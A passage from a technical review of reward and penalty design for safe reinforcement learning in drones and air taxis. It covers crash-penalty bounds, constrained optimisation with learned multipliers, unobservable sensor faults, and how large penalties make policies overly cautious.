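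### The "land now" action

An earlier version of the system, described in *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Breeden, 2023), included a "land now" action, a controlled vertical descent from the aircraft's current position. ("AAM" is advanced air mobility, the industry's term for air taxis and similar services.) The 2024 list of actions omits it, so an aircraft that can't reach any vertiport can only keep flying until its energy runs out, when the simulator treats it as being in an uncontrolled fall.

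The 2023 reward subtracts points for choosing "land now" and further points that increase with the aircraft's distance from the destination when it lands. It has no term for people on the ground, although the simulator provides population data. An emergency landing in an empty park would therefore score the same as one on a crowded pavement at the same distance from the destination. For landings at vertiports, the reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0005 degrees, about 55 metres from north to south. An aircraft that lands 55 metres north of the centre gets 61 per cent of the points, and one 110 metres north gets about 14 per cent.

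The paper gives no values for these rewards and penalties and no results for a trained agent, so it doesn't show whether the action helped. The action would help only if a controlled landing in an open space scored less than reaching a vertiport but clearly more than running out of energy. Combined with the population penalty of 2024, the action would let an aircraft with no vertiport in reach look for an empty place while it could still steer.

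### How the learned agents performed

In 2024, Alvarez and colleagues trained two agents, one with the learning algorithm SACD-A and the other with D2MAV-A. They compared the agents with hand-written rules and with aircraft that followed their flight plans. Under the rules, an aircraft diverts if it lacks the energy to finish its route or if a hazard ahead exceeds a set level. It follows the helicopter routes if they offer a path, and otherwise flies straight to the nearest safe vertiport. The comparison covered 100 simulated days, with an area where aircraft might lose control placed in the path of most planned traffic.

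| Controller | Reached a vertiport | Lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agent, SACD-A | 95.2% | 0.07% |
| Learned agent, D2MAV-A | 91.6% | – |
| Hand-written rules | 76.1% | 21.8% |
| No intervention | 46.2% | – |

The learned agents' advantage comes from avoiding the hazard. If all the remaining flights ended with an empty battery, about 4.7 per cent of aircraft ran out of power under SACD-A, compared with about 2.1 per cent under the rules. The rules may therefore have done better on the battery problem alone, though their results varied more from day to day.

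The rules were also handicapped in avoiding the hazard. They accepted routes with a hazard value of up to 0.2, as if this were a 20 per cent chance of losing control. In the simulator, however, an aircraft loses control when the hazard value exceeds a random number drawn from a narrow bell curve centred on zero. On any reading of that formula, 0.2 exceeds more than half the numbers drawn. Alvarez and colleagues give a different reason, that the rules had too little information about the whole area. They report that a stricter limit led to longer routes and more empty batteries. When they tested aircraft that started with only 20 to 90 kWh, the learned agents' results were similar, but more aircraft ran out of energy.

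Some of the learned routes had unexpected features that might make them unsuitable for real operations. The reward does little to prevent this, because a hundred changes of heading subtract only 0.1 points. It also doesn't measure how predictable a route is, although air traffic controllers and pilots of other aircraft need predictable routes.

The agents also lost skills during training. One that had been learning to avoid loss of control began to prevent more empty batteries, but forgot part of what it had learned about avoiding loss of control. Alvarez and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill while a network learns a new one. In response, they doubled the store of past experience used in training from 4 to 8 million steps. The reward itself may have contributed. Including the 1 point an aircraft misses by not reaching its destination, running out of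 energy lowers its score by about 3 points and losing control by about 1.24, before the penalty for time in the hazard. An agent that prevents one empty battery but loses control two more times therefore raises its average reward. Alvarez and colleagues updated the saved network only when the average reward improved, and this check cannot detect such a trade-off.

Training took more than 798 million simulated flights, and the designers tuned the reward values by hand, one at a time. They report no casualty estimates for the final agents, so the effect of the population penalty is unknown.

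### Flying back to recharge

A drone that can recharge must repeatedly choose whether to land, since each landing takes time but makes another flight possible. *Learning to Recharge* gives no reward for landing, which is worthwhile only because the mission continues afterwards. The simulated drone photographs an area from above, earning 0.01 points for each new cell of the map and losing 0.02 points per step. A full battery lasts 100 steps, and each step of charging adds two steps of flight.

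This works because the program blocks every move that would leave the drone unable to reach a landing site. The researchers also trained drones with less protection, replacing the missing blocks with a 5-point penalty that ended the flight:

- With no blocking at all, two of the three trained drones never took off, and the third flew out and didn't come back.
- When the program blocked only impossible actions, such as flying east while on the ground, the drones still crashed in 10 to 20 per cent of flights and never completed a mission.
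- When it also blocked entry to no-fly zones, the drones completed 90 to 95 per cent of missions and crashed in the rest.

With full protection, the drones had no crashes or other violations in training. Drones trained and tested on a single map needed 24 to 31 per cent fewer steps than a hand-written planner that always sent the drone to the nearest uncovered area.

Whether the penalty of 5 discouraged crashing also depended on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, all future step penalties together total at most 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 points, so a drone loses more by crashing than by flying on. With γ = 0.999, they can total up to 20, and a drone that hasn't yet learned to finish the mission scores higher by crashing. The researchers observed this when they raised the discount factor during training, and kept it at 0.99 for the drones without full protection.

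Even with full protection, an old battery, strong wind or a failed cell may leave a real drone stranded, so the designer still has to weigh the chance of arriving against the reward for diverting.

### Failures the policy cannot observe

If two situations produce the same observations, a policy has to respond to both in the same way, even if one of them is an emergency. *Learning to Recharge* shows this without any fault. A drone that took off, found nothing new and recharged at the same place would see exactly the same map and battery level as before, so it repeated the same flight for ever. Without a record of where they had been, drones that always chose their highest-rated action failed to finish 4.5 per cent of missions on familiar maps. Adding random numbers to the input cut this to 0.3 per cent, because the drone no longer saw the same thing twice. Adding a map of recent positions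 cut it to 1.1 per cent, and also shortened the routes. (Loops that exist to collect a landing bonus are a separate problem.)

A faulty battery gauge is more dangerous. Suppose it sticks at a normal reading in one flight out of 1,000 while the battery runs down, and the aircraft then falls. With the air-taxi rewards, continuing at that reading is worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 2 = 0.997 points on average, and diverting is worth 0.5. The best policy is therefore to continue, even though the aircraft with the faulty gauge will fall. A penalty above 499 would make diverting score higher, but the 999 aircraft with working gauges would then divert too, because their gauges show the same reading.

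The policy's input therefore has to reflect the failure. The agents in Alvarez and colleagues' study receive the remaining energy and the rate at which the aircraft uses it, so they can detect a battery that drains too fast. They don't receive the battery's probability of sudden failure, so they can't distinguish an unreliable battery from a reliable one until it stops. The study's navigation hazard is easier to handle than a real sensor fault because the agents receive hazard values for the area around them before they enter it. The near-zero rate of lost control shows that the agents can avoid a known hazardous area, but it doesn't show whether they can cope once navigation has failed.

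In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) give the policy of a 38-gram drone its battery voltage, a useful sign of the battery's condition. The drone flies circles and race laps in the real world. To test whether the policy used the voltage, they replaced the reading in simulation with a recording from a battery in a different condition. The drone then followed fast circles less accurately, while the effect on racing was smaller. The policy had learned to depend on the voltage, so a wrong reading can make the drone fly worse.

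*PerchRL* (2026) trains a drone to perch on tilted, moving platforms. When the camera loses sight of the platform, the policy can still use the time since the last sighting, which it receives as an input. An additional reward penalises errors in the platform's estimated position and encourages the drone to point its camera at the platform. *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters* (2026) rewards the drone for landing successfully and for pointing its camera at the centre of the platform.

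A wrong measurement that looks right is harder to handle than a missing one. *RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier* (2026) describes a small drone that lands on a larger one in mid-air, using precise satellite positioning and a camera. In one type of failure, the small drone stayed almost still for more than two seconds without landing, apparently because the policy was acting on an estimate that wrongly showed zero error. No landing reward could have corrected this in flight, because the policy's input showed the drone already in the right place. A second, independent measurement might have revealed the error.

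### After a rotor or a camera fails

Much of the research on broken components rewards the drone for staying in the air. In *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a drone that loses one propeller is rewarded for staying close to the height where the failure happened and for rotating as little as possible. The designers adjusted the weights of these terms to make it hover for longer. This reward would give the best score to a drone that held its height perfectly until its battery ran out and it fell. A landing reward would have to replace the fixed target height with one that descends at a speed the damaged drone can still control.

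Other studies also leave out landing. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) keeps a drone with weakened motors hovering by adding a learned correction to a conventional controller, with the correction limited to 20 per cent of the controller's command. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a recovery as successful if the drone ends within 10 centimetres vertically and 50 centimetres horizontally of its target position. *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) aims to let a drone finish its planned route after losing its camera feed for several seconds. That is a reasonable goal for a short interruption, but if the feed doesn't return, the drone needs a cutoff after which it abandons the route and lands.

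A drone must still stay under control before it can choose a landing site, and results on control are better. A quadrotor that loses one rotor completely can no longer control which way it faces. *Learning-Based Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadrotor with Rotor Failure* (2025) trains a policy to control the rest of its motion, using information about the fault during training. In simulation, the policy in *MAVEN* (2026) kept a 330-gram drone agile with up to 60 per cent of the thrust missing from one rotor, although it had trained on losses of at most 50 per cent. A standard policy trained only on a healthy drone was brittle. Including failures in training therefore matters at least as much as rewarding the right response to them.

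This can also be done without learning. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) uses a program that detects the failed rotor and passes the result to a conventional controller and a route planner. A real drone flew with a failed rotor through cluttered rooms and an unfamiliar forest. A separate detector like this could also supply the missing input to a learned landing policy.

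*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) comes closer to landing with a fault. It compares a learned controller with a conventional one on a real robot that changes from a flying to a driving shape as it lands. The learned controller worked on the real robot only because its training varied the motor response and other properties. The conventional controller needed no such preparation, but it recovered less well from disturbances when an actuator had failed and it had no information about the failure.

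Studies of landing on ships usually assume a fully working drone, but some of their rewards would suit an emergency. *WaveLander* (2026) rewards descending towards a level deck and retreating from a steeply tilted one, and discourages long waits. *Prediction-Informed Landing Window Planning for UAV Landing on USV* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast of the deck's tilt over the next second. Its simulation uses motion data from a real vessel, and the drone gains 5,000 points for a successful landing and loses 2,000 for any other ending.

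Suppose that drone could land now with a 70 per cent chance of success, or wait for a level deck and succeed 95 per cent of the time. With a healthy battery, waiting is better. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the battery fails during the wait, the chance of success falls to 66.5 per cent, and landing now scores higher. The reward doesn't need a battery term, because the 2,000-point penalty already covers a drone that falls into the sea. But the policy couldn't learn to tell a healthy battery from a failing one, since none of its 14 inputs describes the battery.

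## How large a penalty has to be

Designers chose most of the penalties described so far by hand or by comparing a few routes. Under certain conditions, they can instead calculate a large enough crash penalty in advance. The calculation starts at the last moment when the drone could still have avoided the crash.

### When a crash can no longer be avoided

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from the wall and has no room to turn, a crash is already unavoidable. Braking only delays the impact from 0.8 to 1.1 seconds and makes it gentler.

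In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if the machine can no longer avoid failure from it, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) work with the opposite set, the viability kernel, which contains every state from which the machine can still avoid failure forever.

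In an irrecoverable state, every action leads to a crash. A crash penalty can then at most give the drone a reason to delay the crash, because discounting shrinks later penalties. To prevent the crash, the penalty has to change a decision the drone makes while it can still stop, up to 2 seconds before impact. For a controller that acts 25 times a second, that is up to 50 steps before impact.

A low battery can make the delay much longer. If a drone is over a forest with five minutes of charge left and the nearest landing site is six minutes away, it will fly normally for another 300 one-second steps before it falls.

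### Deriving a sufficient penalty

Thomas and colleagues assume that a crash follows within H steps of any action that leads to an irrecoverable state. The designer has to know H, or an upper limit on it, but doesn't need to know which states are irrecoverable. After the crash, the drone receives −C at every step forever. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

A constant reward r at every step for ever has a discounted total of r / (1 − γ). The best possible result of an unsafe action is therefore the highest reward for H steps, followed by the penalty:

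value of an unsafe action ≤ (r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ) / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the drone able to avoid a crash for ever. In the worst case it earns the lowest reward at every step:

value of a safe action ≥ r_min / (1 − γ)

If the second value is higher than the first, every safe action scores higher than every unsafe one. Solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between −0.1 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed about 0.8 if the crash comes within 50 steps, and about 21 if it can take up to 300 steps.

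Most drone rewards subtract a crash penalty once and end the episode. To be equivalent to subtracting C at every step forever, starting at the crash, this one-off penalty must be C / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ = 0.99, that is a hundred times C.

| Steps until the crash | C per step, γ = 0.99 | One-off penalty, γ = 0.99 | One-off penalty, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
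| 50 | 0.8 | 82 | 156 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 201 | 216 |
| 300 | 21 | 2,143 | 485 |
| 1,000 | 25,500 | 2.5 million | 1,992 |

In the first row, the crash is immediate and the drone gains nothing beforehand. The crash penalty only has to exceed the sum of all future step penalties. Otherwise the drone could get a higher return by crashing than by flying on, as the delivery drone stuck in a headwind could.

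The required penalty grows down the table because discounting weakens its effect on earlier decisions. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 300 steps away keeps only 5 per cent of its size, while the rewards the drone collects sooner keep nearly their full value. A discount factor of 0.999 makes late crashes easier to deter but early ones harder, as *Learning to Recharge* reports.

The 2 seconds of braking in the wall example take 50 steps at 25 commands per second and 1,000 steps at 500 commands per second. If a designer sped up the controller this way without changing γ or the reward range per step, the one-off penalty would have to rise from 82 to 2.5 million.

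The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but it may be far larger than necessary because the formula compares the best conceivable unsafe flight with the worst conceivable safe one. If the delivery drone can earn an arrival bonus of 50, r_max becomes 50, and the one-off penalty for a 50-step delay rises from 82 to about 3,280. This happens because the formula counts the bonus at every step of the unsafe flight, although the drone can collect it only once.

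Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated walking and running robots, not on drones. Their program learned a model of each robot's motion, used it to predict 10 steps ahead, and recalculated C from the rewards seen so far. It scored as well as or better than several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer falls. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer falls but slower learning.

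### Why a still larger penalty changes nothing

Massiani and colleagues proved more generally that, under their assumptions, there is always a finite penalty above which every best policy avoids failure whenever it can. Raising the penalty further does not change how well the policy does its task, because it changes only the scores of flights that crash.

The threshold depends strongly on the same quantities as before. In one of their examples, a robot drives along a shelf that takes 5 seconds to cross, losing 1 point per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second while it falls. A reward one second away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. If the fall takes 1 second, the penalty on impact has to exceed 4.4 points. If the fall takes 5 seconds, it has to exceed 295 points.

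They conclude that when one unsafe state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. Verraest and colleagues did something similar with their racing drone by ending the episode when it descended quickly near the ground, before any impact.

The size of the penalty needed also depends on the other rewards. In a second example, a simulated satellite had to hold its distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the exact target state and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. Massiani and colleagues then rewarded the satellite for being near the target distance at any speed. This also rewarded states in which it was moving too fast to be saved, so the penalty had to rise to 111. When the reward instead subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to be 136, because safe states now had negative scores.

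Drone reward functions often include a progress reward, which gives the drone points for racing towards a wall until the moment of impact, and a per-step penalty, which lowers the score for safe flight. Both can increase the crash penalty needed to deter collisions. A proximity penalty can do the same if it subtracts many points in places where the drone could have stayed safely.

Massiani and colleagues warn against choosing an enormous penalty, even though it would work in theory, because very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and make the calculation numerically ill-conditioned. A network that must predict a score of −2.5 million for a crash may not distinguish between two safe routes whose scores differ by only a point or two. The researchers expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although designers can rarely calculate it exactly from the formula.

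### Checking the premises against a real flight

Both results depend on premises that a drone meets only in part.

| Premise | In a real flight |
|---|---|
| The same action in the same state always has the same result | False in gusts |
| Rewards have an upper and a lower limit | True of almost any reward a designer would write |
| From an irrecoverable state, the crash comes within a known time | Usually true, since the battery limits how long the drone can delay it |
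| The flight starts where the drone can still avoid a crash | Usually true, but not after take-off with a failing battery |
| Training finds the best policy | Unproven for neural networks |

The last premise matters for nearly every drone in current research. The proof assumes that the scores of safe and irrecoverable states are independent, but a neural network computes both with the same weights, so a penalty for crashing can also distort its estimates for safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in that case.

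### Policies that stay partly random

Some training methods deliberately keep the policy random. Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, adds a reward for varied behaviour, multiplied by a number called the temperature. The drone then has some chance of picking any possible action, including one that makes a crash unavoidable.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, proved that for such a policy no finite penalty gives complete safety. A large enough penalty can push the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level, but never to zero. Suppose the drone has one safe and one fatal action, and the fatal one scores 5 points less. With only these two actions,

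probability of the fatal action = 1 / (1 + e^(difference in score / temperature))

At a temperature of 1, the probability of each fatal choice is 0.67 per cent, which gives the drone about a 50 per cent chance of crashing over 100 such decisions. At a temperature of 2, the probability of each fatal choice is 7.6 per cent, and the difference in score would have to double to bring it back down to 0.67 per cent. The penalty therefore has to increase as the drone's choices become more random.

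Designers can avoid most of the problem by switching off the randomness after training, so that the drone always takes its most likely action. Massiani and colleagues proved that, assuming deterministic physics, this action is safe when the penalty exceeds some finite value.

Training with randomness can also create the safety margin that a crash penalty alone does not. Fewer actions are safe near an obstacle, so the drone can vary its behaviour less there and earns more by staying away. In one simulation, researchers rewarded a pendulum for leaning towards 40 degrees, further than its motor could hold, and subtracted 90 points if it fell past 90 degrees. At higher training temperatures, the pendulum stayed closer to upright and withstood larger random errors in its motor commands. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and in some runs it learned to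 stand still.

### In gusts, the penalty becomes an exchange rate

Outdoors, a strong enough gust can push a drone into an obstacle from almost anywhere on its route. If no state is completely safe, the viability kernel is empty, and there are no safe actions for the proofs to compare with unsafe ones.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics, but it gives no usable penalty. Even an acceptable action carries a crash risk of up to p, while a worse action leads to a crash within H steps with probability at least q. They note that q cannot exceed p. A larger penalty therefore lowers their worst-case score for the acceptable action faster than their best-case score for the worse one, and no value of C satisfies the condition.

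The size of the penalty determines how much risk a system will take for a given gain in reward, as the near-collision penalty does in ACAS X. If a shortcut between two buildings saves a delivery drone 5 points and raises its crash risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the drone takes the shortcut unless a crash lowers its score by more than 5,000 points in total. With a loss of 10,000 points, it would take the long way round but still accept an extra crash risk of 1 in 100,000 to save half a point elsewhere.

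Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, deal with this by redefining safety. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve, which may be well above zero. If the flight ends at a crash or a goal and there is no discounting, a penalty above this level is enough:

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

D is the longest average time that any policy takes to end the flight. K measures how much control the drone has over whether it crashes. Each pair of policies has a state where their crash probabilities differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. With rewards between −0.1 and 1 and flights of up to 200 steps, the formula gives 220 if K is 1 and 22,000 if K is 0.01.

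For a real drone, K is practically zero, because the crash probability is almost the same whether the drone passes a tree at 70 or 71 centimetres. The formula then gives no finite penalty. This agrees with the exchange rate, since there is always some reduction in risk too small to be worth the extra time it takes.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also let a simple program learn its own penalty while crossing a grid next to a pool of lava. At each step, a random move replaced the one it had chosen with a probability between 0 and 50 per cent. As this probability rose, the program learned a larger penalty and became more cautious, but it still fell into the lava more often because it could not control the random moves.

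### Setting a limit and letting training find the penalty

Any penalty implies accepting some level of risk when there are gusts, so a designer can choose the acceptable risk directly instead. In a constrained Markov decision process, the drone receives a reward and a separate safety cost after each step. The designer sets a limit on the average safety cost and looks for the policy with the highest return that stays below it.

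A common way to solve this is to combine the two numbers with a weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

score = return − λ × (average cost − limit)

For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary penalty. The difference is that training adjusts λ along with the policy:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit))

Here η is a small number that sets how fast λ changes. If the drone breaks the limit, λ rises and unsafe behaviour loses more points in the next round of training. If the drone is safer than necessary, λ falls, but never below zero. Sunberg and colleagues proposed adjusting the near-collision penalty by hand in the same way to meet an acceptable risk ratio.

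The multiplier λ stops changing when training ends. If the weather in service is worse than in the simulator, λ will not increase, and the drone may exceed the limit.

Sometimes no penalty, whatever its size, makes the drone prefer the best policy within a risk limit. Suppose a shortcut saves 10 points but has a 2 per cent crash risk, a detour has no crash risk, and the designer allows a risk of 1 per cent. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut half the time. But the drone scores highest by always taking the shortcut if the crash penalty is below 500 points, and by never taking it if the penalty is higher. At exactly 500, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, including those that break the limit. Massiani and colleagues gave a similar example in 2021 and concluded that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. The problem is milder when the drone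 can adjust its risk smoothly, for example by flying a little further from a wall.

### Safe PPO in a simulated forest

*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, published in July 2026, applies this method to a drone. It adds a multiplier to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The simulated drone crosses a 40-metre square filled with cylinders, using a sparse laser scanner with a range of 4 metres. The safety cost is 1 for a collision or a serious boundary violation, plus a weighted amount that grows as the drone gets closer to the nearest obstacle within a set margin. The limit applies to the average cost per step.

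| Training method | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles | 300 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 83.6% | 69.5% | 60.9% |
| With a new network for the laser data | 86.7% | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| With the safety constraint as well | 96.9% | 90.6% | 86.7% |
| With training in stages as well | 96.9% | 95.3% | 94.5% |

Each figure is the share of flights that reached the goal without a collision. Adding the constraint raised success by 10 percentage points with 100 obstacles and by about 20 with 200 or 300. Every figure is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that each is based on 128 test flights, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

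It is less clear whether the multiplier caused the improvement. All versions kept the fixed collision penalty of 50. Their reward also included a term for distance from obstacles, but this was averaged over all the laser beams, so one branch close to the drone hardly changed it. The safety cost was the first term to depend on the nearest obstacle. A fixed penalty on the same quantity might have worked just as well, but the researchers did not test one. They also did not report the final multiplier, the limit, or whether the trained drone stayed within it.

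### What an average limit leaves unprotected

A limit on the average cost per step can allow frequent crashes when flights are long. Suppose the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, flights last 200 steps and the limit is 0.001. The limit then allows an average total cost of 0.2 per flight, so a drone that crashes in one flight out of five meets it. An average over many flights also doesn't show where the crashes happen. A drone could meet the limit if it flew safely on most routes but hit the same power line every time on one of them.

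When the cost includes close passes, many harmless moments can also outweigh a few dangerous ones in the total. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Its cost for a single step is close to zero in open air, about 0.2 at a clearance of 40 centimetres and about 1 at contact. A drone that keeps a clearance of 40 centimetres for 300 steps has a total cost of about 60. A second drone that touches an obstacle in one of its 300 steps and stays far from everything in the rest has a total of about 1. Any limit on the total or the average that rejects the second flight also rejects the first.

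Tan and colleagues therefore combine the steps with a formula that gives most weight to the worst moments:

cost of the flight = ln(average of e^(20 × cost of each step)) / 20

The careful flight now has a cost of 0.2 and the one with the collision about 0.7, so their limit of 0.35 would separate the two flights. They tested the measure on simulated flights by several policies. For a randomly chosen pair of flights, one with a collision and one without, the new measure ranks the colliding flight as worse 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 69.7 per cent for the total cost.

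Training can still allow rare collisions. It combines the costs of 256 flights at a time, using a gentler version of the same formula. If one flight touches an obstacle and the rest stay far away, the combined cost is only about 0.03, well within the limit.

### A learned multiplier compared with fixed ones

Tan and colleagues trained several versions of their simulated quadrotor and tested each in 10,240 scenarios with obstacles. A drone in this simulator can fly through an obstacle and keep going, so a flight can count as both a collision and an arrival.

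| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 4 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Fixed multiplier of 16 | 67.9% | 8.7% |
| Fixed multiplier of 32 | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Learned multiplier, final value 2.29 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Limit of 5 on the total cost | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Limit of 40 on the total cost | 97.7% | 92.8% |
| Earlier method with a different fixed penalty | 100% | 0.0% |

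The learned multiplier ended below 4, yet the drone collided far less often than with a fixed multiplier of 4. If training always found the best policy for a given penalty, the lower multiplier could not have led to fewer collisions, because a larger multiplier never makes the best policy less safe by the measure it penalises. The course of training must therefore affect safety, as well as the final penalty. The learned multiplier started at 8, which may have led the drone to avoid obstacles early in training, but Tan and colleagues did not test that explanation.

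The two versions with a limit on the total cost either were too cautious to arrive or flew through almost everything. They also used a different training algorithm, so the type of limit may not explain the whole gap.

A well-chosen fixed penalty was the safest option in these scenes. The earlier method, which Tan and colleagues retrained for the comparison, had no collisions and kept much further from obstacles, though it followed the desired speed less closely and less smoothly. In denser scenes, with eight obstacles instead of four, the earlier method reached the goal in 58.3 per cent of flights, compared with 99.0 per cent for the learned multiplier. Neither method was safe in the denser scenes, since in the worst 5 per cent of flights the drone went at least 19 centimetres into an obstacle with the learned multiplier and at least 38 centimetres with the earlier method.

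Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found a case in which a penalty worked better than a limit. In their simulation of a ground robot, any collision ended the episode. Robots trained with two constrained methods still collided often, even with the limit set to zero. The team's learned penalty cut collisions sharply, although the robot earned less reward.

A cost limit that is met in training may be exceeded elsewhere. Tan and colleagues set a limit of 0.35 for training, but flights with the learned multiplier had an average cost of 0.57 in the test scenarios with four obstacles. In 5 per cent of these flights, the drone's centre of mass came within 1.8 centimetres of an obstacle, so a drone with a body and propellers would have collided. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles to compensate for measuring clearance from the centre of mass.

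They then flew a real quadrotor among four cylinders, with a motion-capture system helping to track its position. The quadrotor reached all 12 waypoints in a row. On 11 of the 12 legs it stayed clear of the cylinders, and on the other it went 8 centimetres inside the boundary of one. They did not test it in wind.

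## How large penalties distort behaviour

A large crash penalty can prevent most collisions but make the drone useless. The drone may hover in front of every gap, fly so far round each obstacle that its battery runs low, or land at the first opportunity. Distortion is unwanted behaviour like this, caused by the size of a penalty.

A large penalty can lead a drone to hover instead of flying in two ways. Hovering may score higher than flying under the reward as written, even for a drone that flies as well as possible, in which case the designer has to change the reward. Or flying may score higher for a skilled drone, but training never produces one. The reward can then stay as it is, and a different training method may be enough.

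### The hover-or-fly calculation

Suppose the delivery drone comes to a narrow passage. Flying through earns 10 points, a crash subtracts C points, and hovering outside earns nothing. If p is the chance of a crash, then

average score for flying = 10 × (1 − p) − C × p

Flying beats hovering only if C is below 10 × (1 − p) / p.

| Chance of a crash | Flying pays if the penalty is below | Average score for flying at a penalty of 100 |
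|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | −12 |
| 10% | 90 | −1 |
| 5% | 190 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 990 | 8.9 |

With a penalty of 100, a drone that crashes 5 per cent of the time scores more by flying than by hovering. A drone early in training that crashes 20 per cent of the time loses an average of 12 points per attempt, so training steers it towards hovering. It then gets less practice at flying and may never bring its crash rate below 9.1 per cent, the level at which flying starts to score more than hovering. With a penalty of 300, hovering scores more even at a crash rate of 5 per cent, and more practice helps only if it can bring the rate below 3.2 per cent.

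Massiani and colleagues' proof that a larger penalty does no harm doesn't apply if the drone can't avoid every crash or if training doesn't find the best policy.

To check whether a drone hovers because of its training or its reward, a designer can take a policy that already flies the passage, perhaps one trained with a smaller penalty, and score it with the full penalty. If it scores higher than hovering, the training is at fault. If it scores lower, the reward may favour hovering, though a better policy for flying the passage could still outscore it.

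*Sample Efficient Learning of Path Following and Obstacle Avoidance Behavior for Quadrotors* (2019) gives some evidence that drones perform worse when a large penalty limits their practice, although its penalty was for straying from example paths, not for crashing. With a penalty weight of 10, the trained quadrotor had an average error of 0.84 metres in tests and no collisions. With a weight of 25, it kept closer to the examples during training, but its test error rose to 2.55 metres and it collided. This heavier penalty had suppressed exploration, so the drone had learned little about what to do away from the examples. A weight of 0.1 also led to collisions in tests.

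### Hovering and keeping away

*Learning to Recharge* provides the clearest example of drones avoiding flight, with unprotected drones that never took off. Their training was probably the cause, since better-protected drones learned to complete the same missions.

*Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports a milder form of caution in simulated groups of eight quadrotors. Each drone lost points for its distance from an assigned position, for collisions, and for coming within two frame-widths of another drone. Drones whose neural network averaged the information about all their neighbours stayed further from their positions to keep collisions down. When the network instead gave more weight to the most important neighbours, drones got closer to their positions and also avoided collisions better. The reward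 was the same in both cases, so the extra distance wasn't the best response to it.

Designers can also make hovering less attractive. If hovering outside the passage loses h points, the largest penalty at which flying is still the better choice rises to (10 × (1 − p) + h) / p. For the beginner that crashes 20 per cent of the time, any h above 12 makes flying the better choice at a penalty of 100. *Trajectory Design for UAV-Based Low-Altitude Wireless Networks in Unknown Environments* (2025) subtracts points when the drone flies too slowly, subtracts a growing amount as time passes, and adds a reward for exploration, partly to stop the drone from hovering in safe areas to avoid collisions. But if waiting loses too many points, crashing becomes the better choice, as it did for the delivery drone stuck in a headwind.

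### Changing the collision rule after training

In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, Díez and Aznar (2026) had to balance collision and stopping penalties for wheeled ground robots, not drones. Four simulated robots explore a corridor using only their cameras. A robot earns 5 points for each step forward and 0.5 for each turn, and loses 1 point for stopping and 10 for a collision. In pilot runs, a smaller collision penalty led to reckless driving, and a smaller stopping penalty left the robots standing still instead of entering unfamiliar areas. Díez and Aznar dropped these versions before full training, so the comparison is only qualitative.

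The final version was trained with two evolutionary methods, the cross-entropy method (CEM) and CMA-ES. Both start from a controller that already avoids fixed obstacles. Each tries 32 variations at a time and uses the best scorers to produce the next set, but the two methods choose the new variations differently. During training, any collision ended the episode for all four robots, while in the normal tests a robot that collided lost points but could recover and continue.

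Díez and Aznar then tested the same controllers, without retraining, under a rule that permanently stopped any robot that collided and left it in the corridor as an obstacle for the others. The corridor has 22 sectors, and each figure is an average over 100 trials.

| Training method | Sectors visited, with recovery | Sectors visited, without recovery | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 20.38 | 11.48 | −44% |
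| CMA-ES | 19.44 | 13.61 | −30% |

With recovery, the CEM controller visited every sector in 55 trials, compared with 10 for the CMA-ES controller. It did this by driving forward aggressively, and it depended on continuing after a collision. The CMA-ES controller turned away from obstacles more often. The reward favours turning over stopping as a form of caution, since turning earns half a point while stopping loses a whole one.

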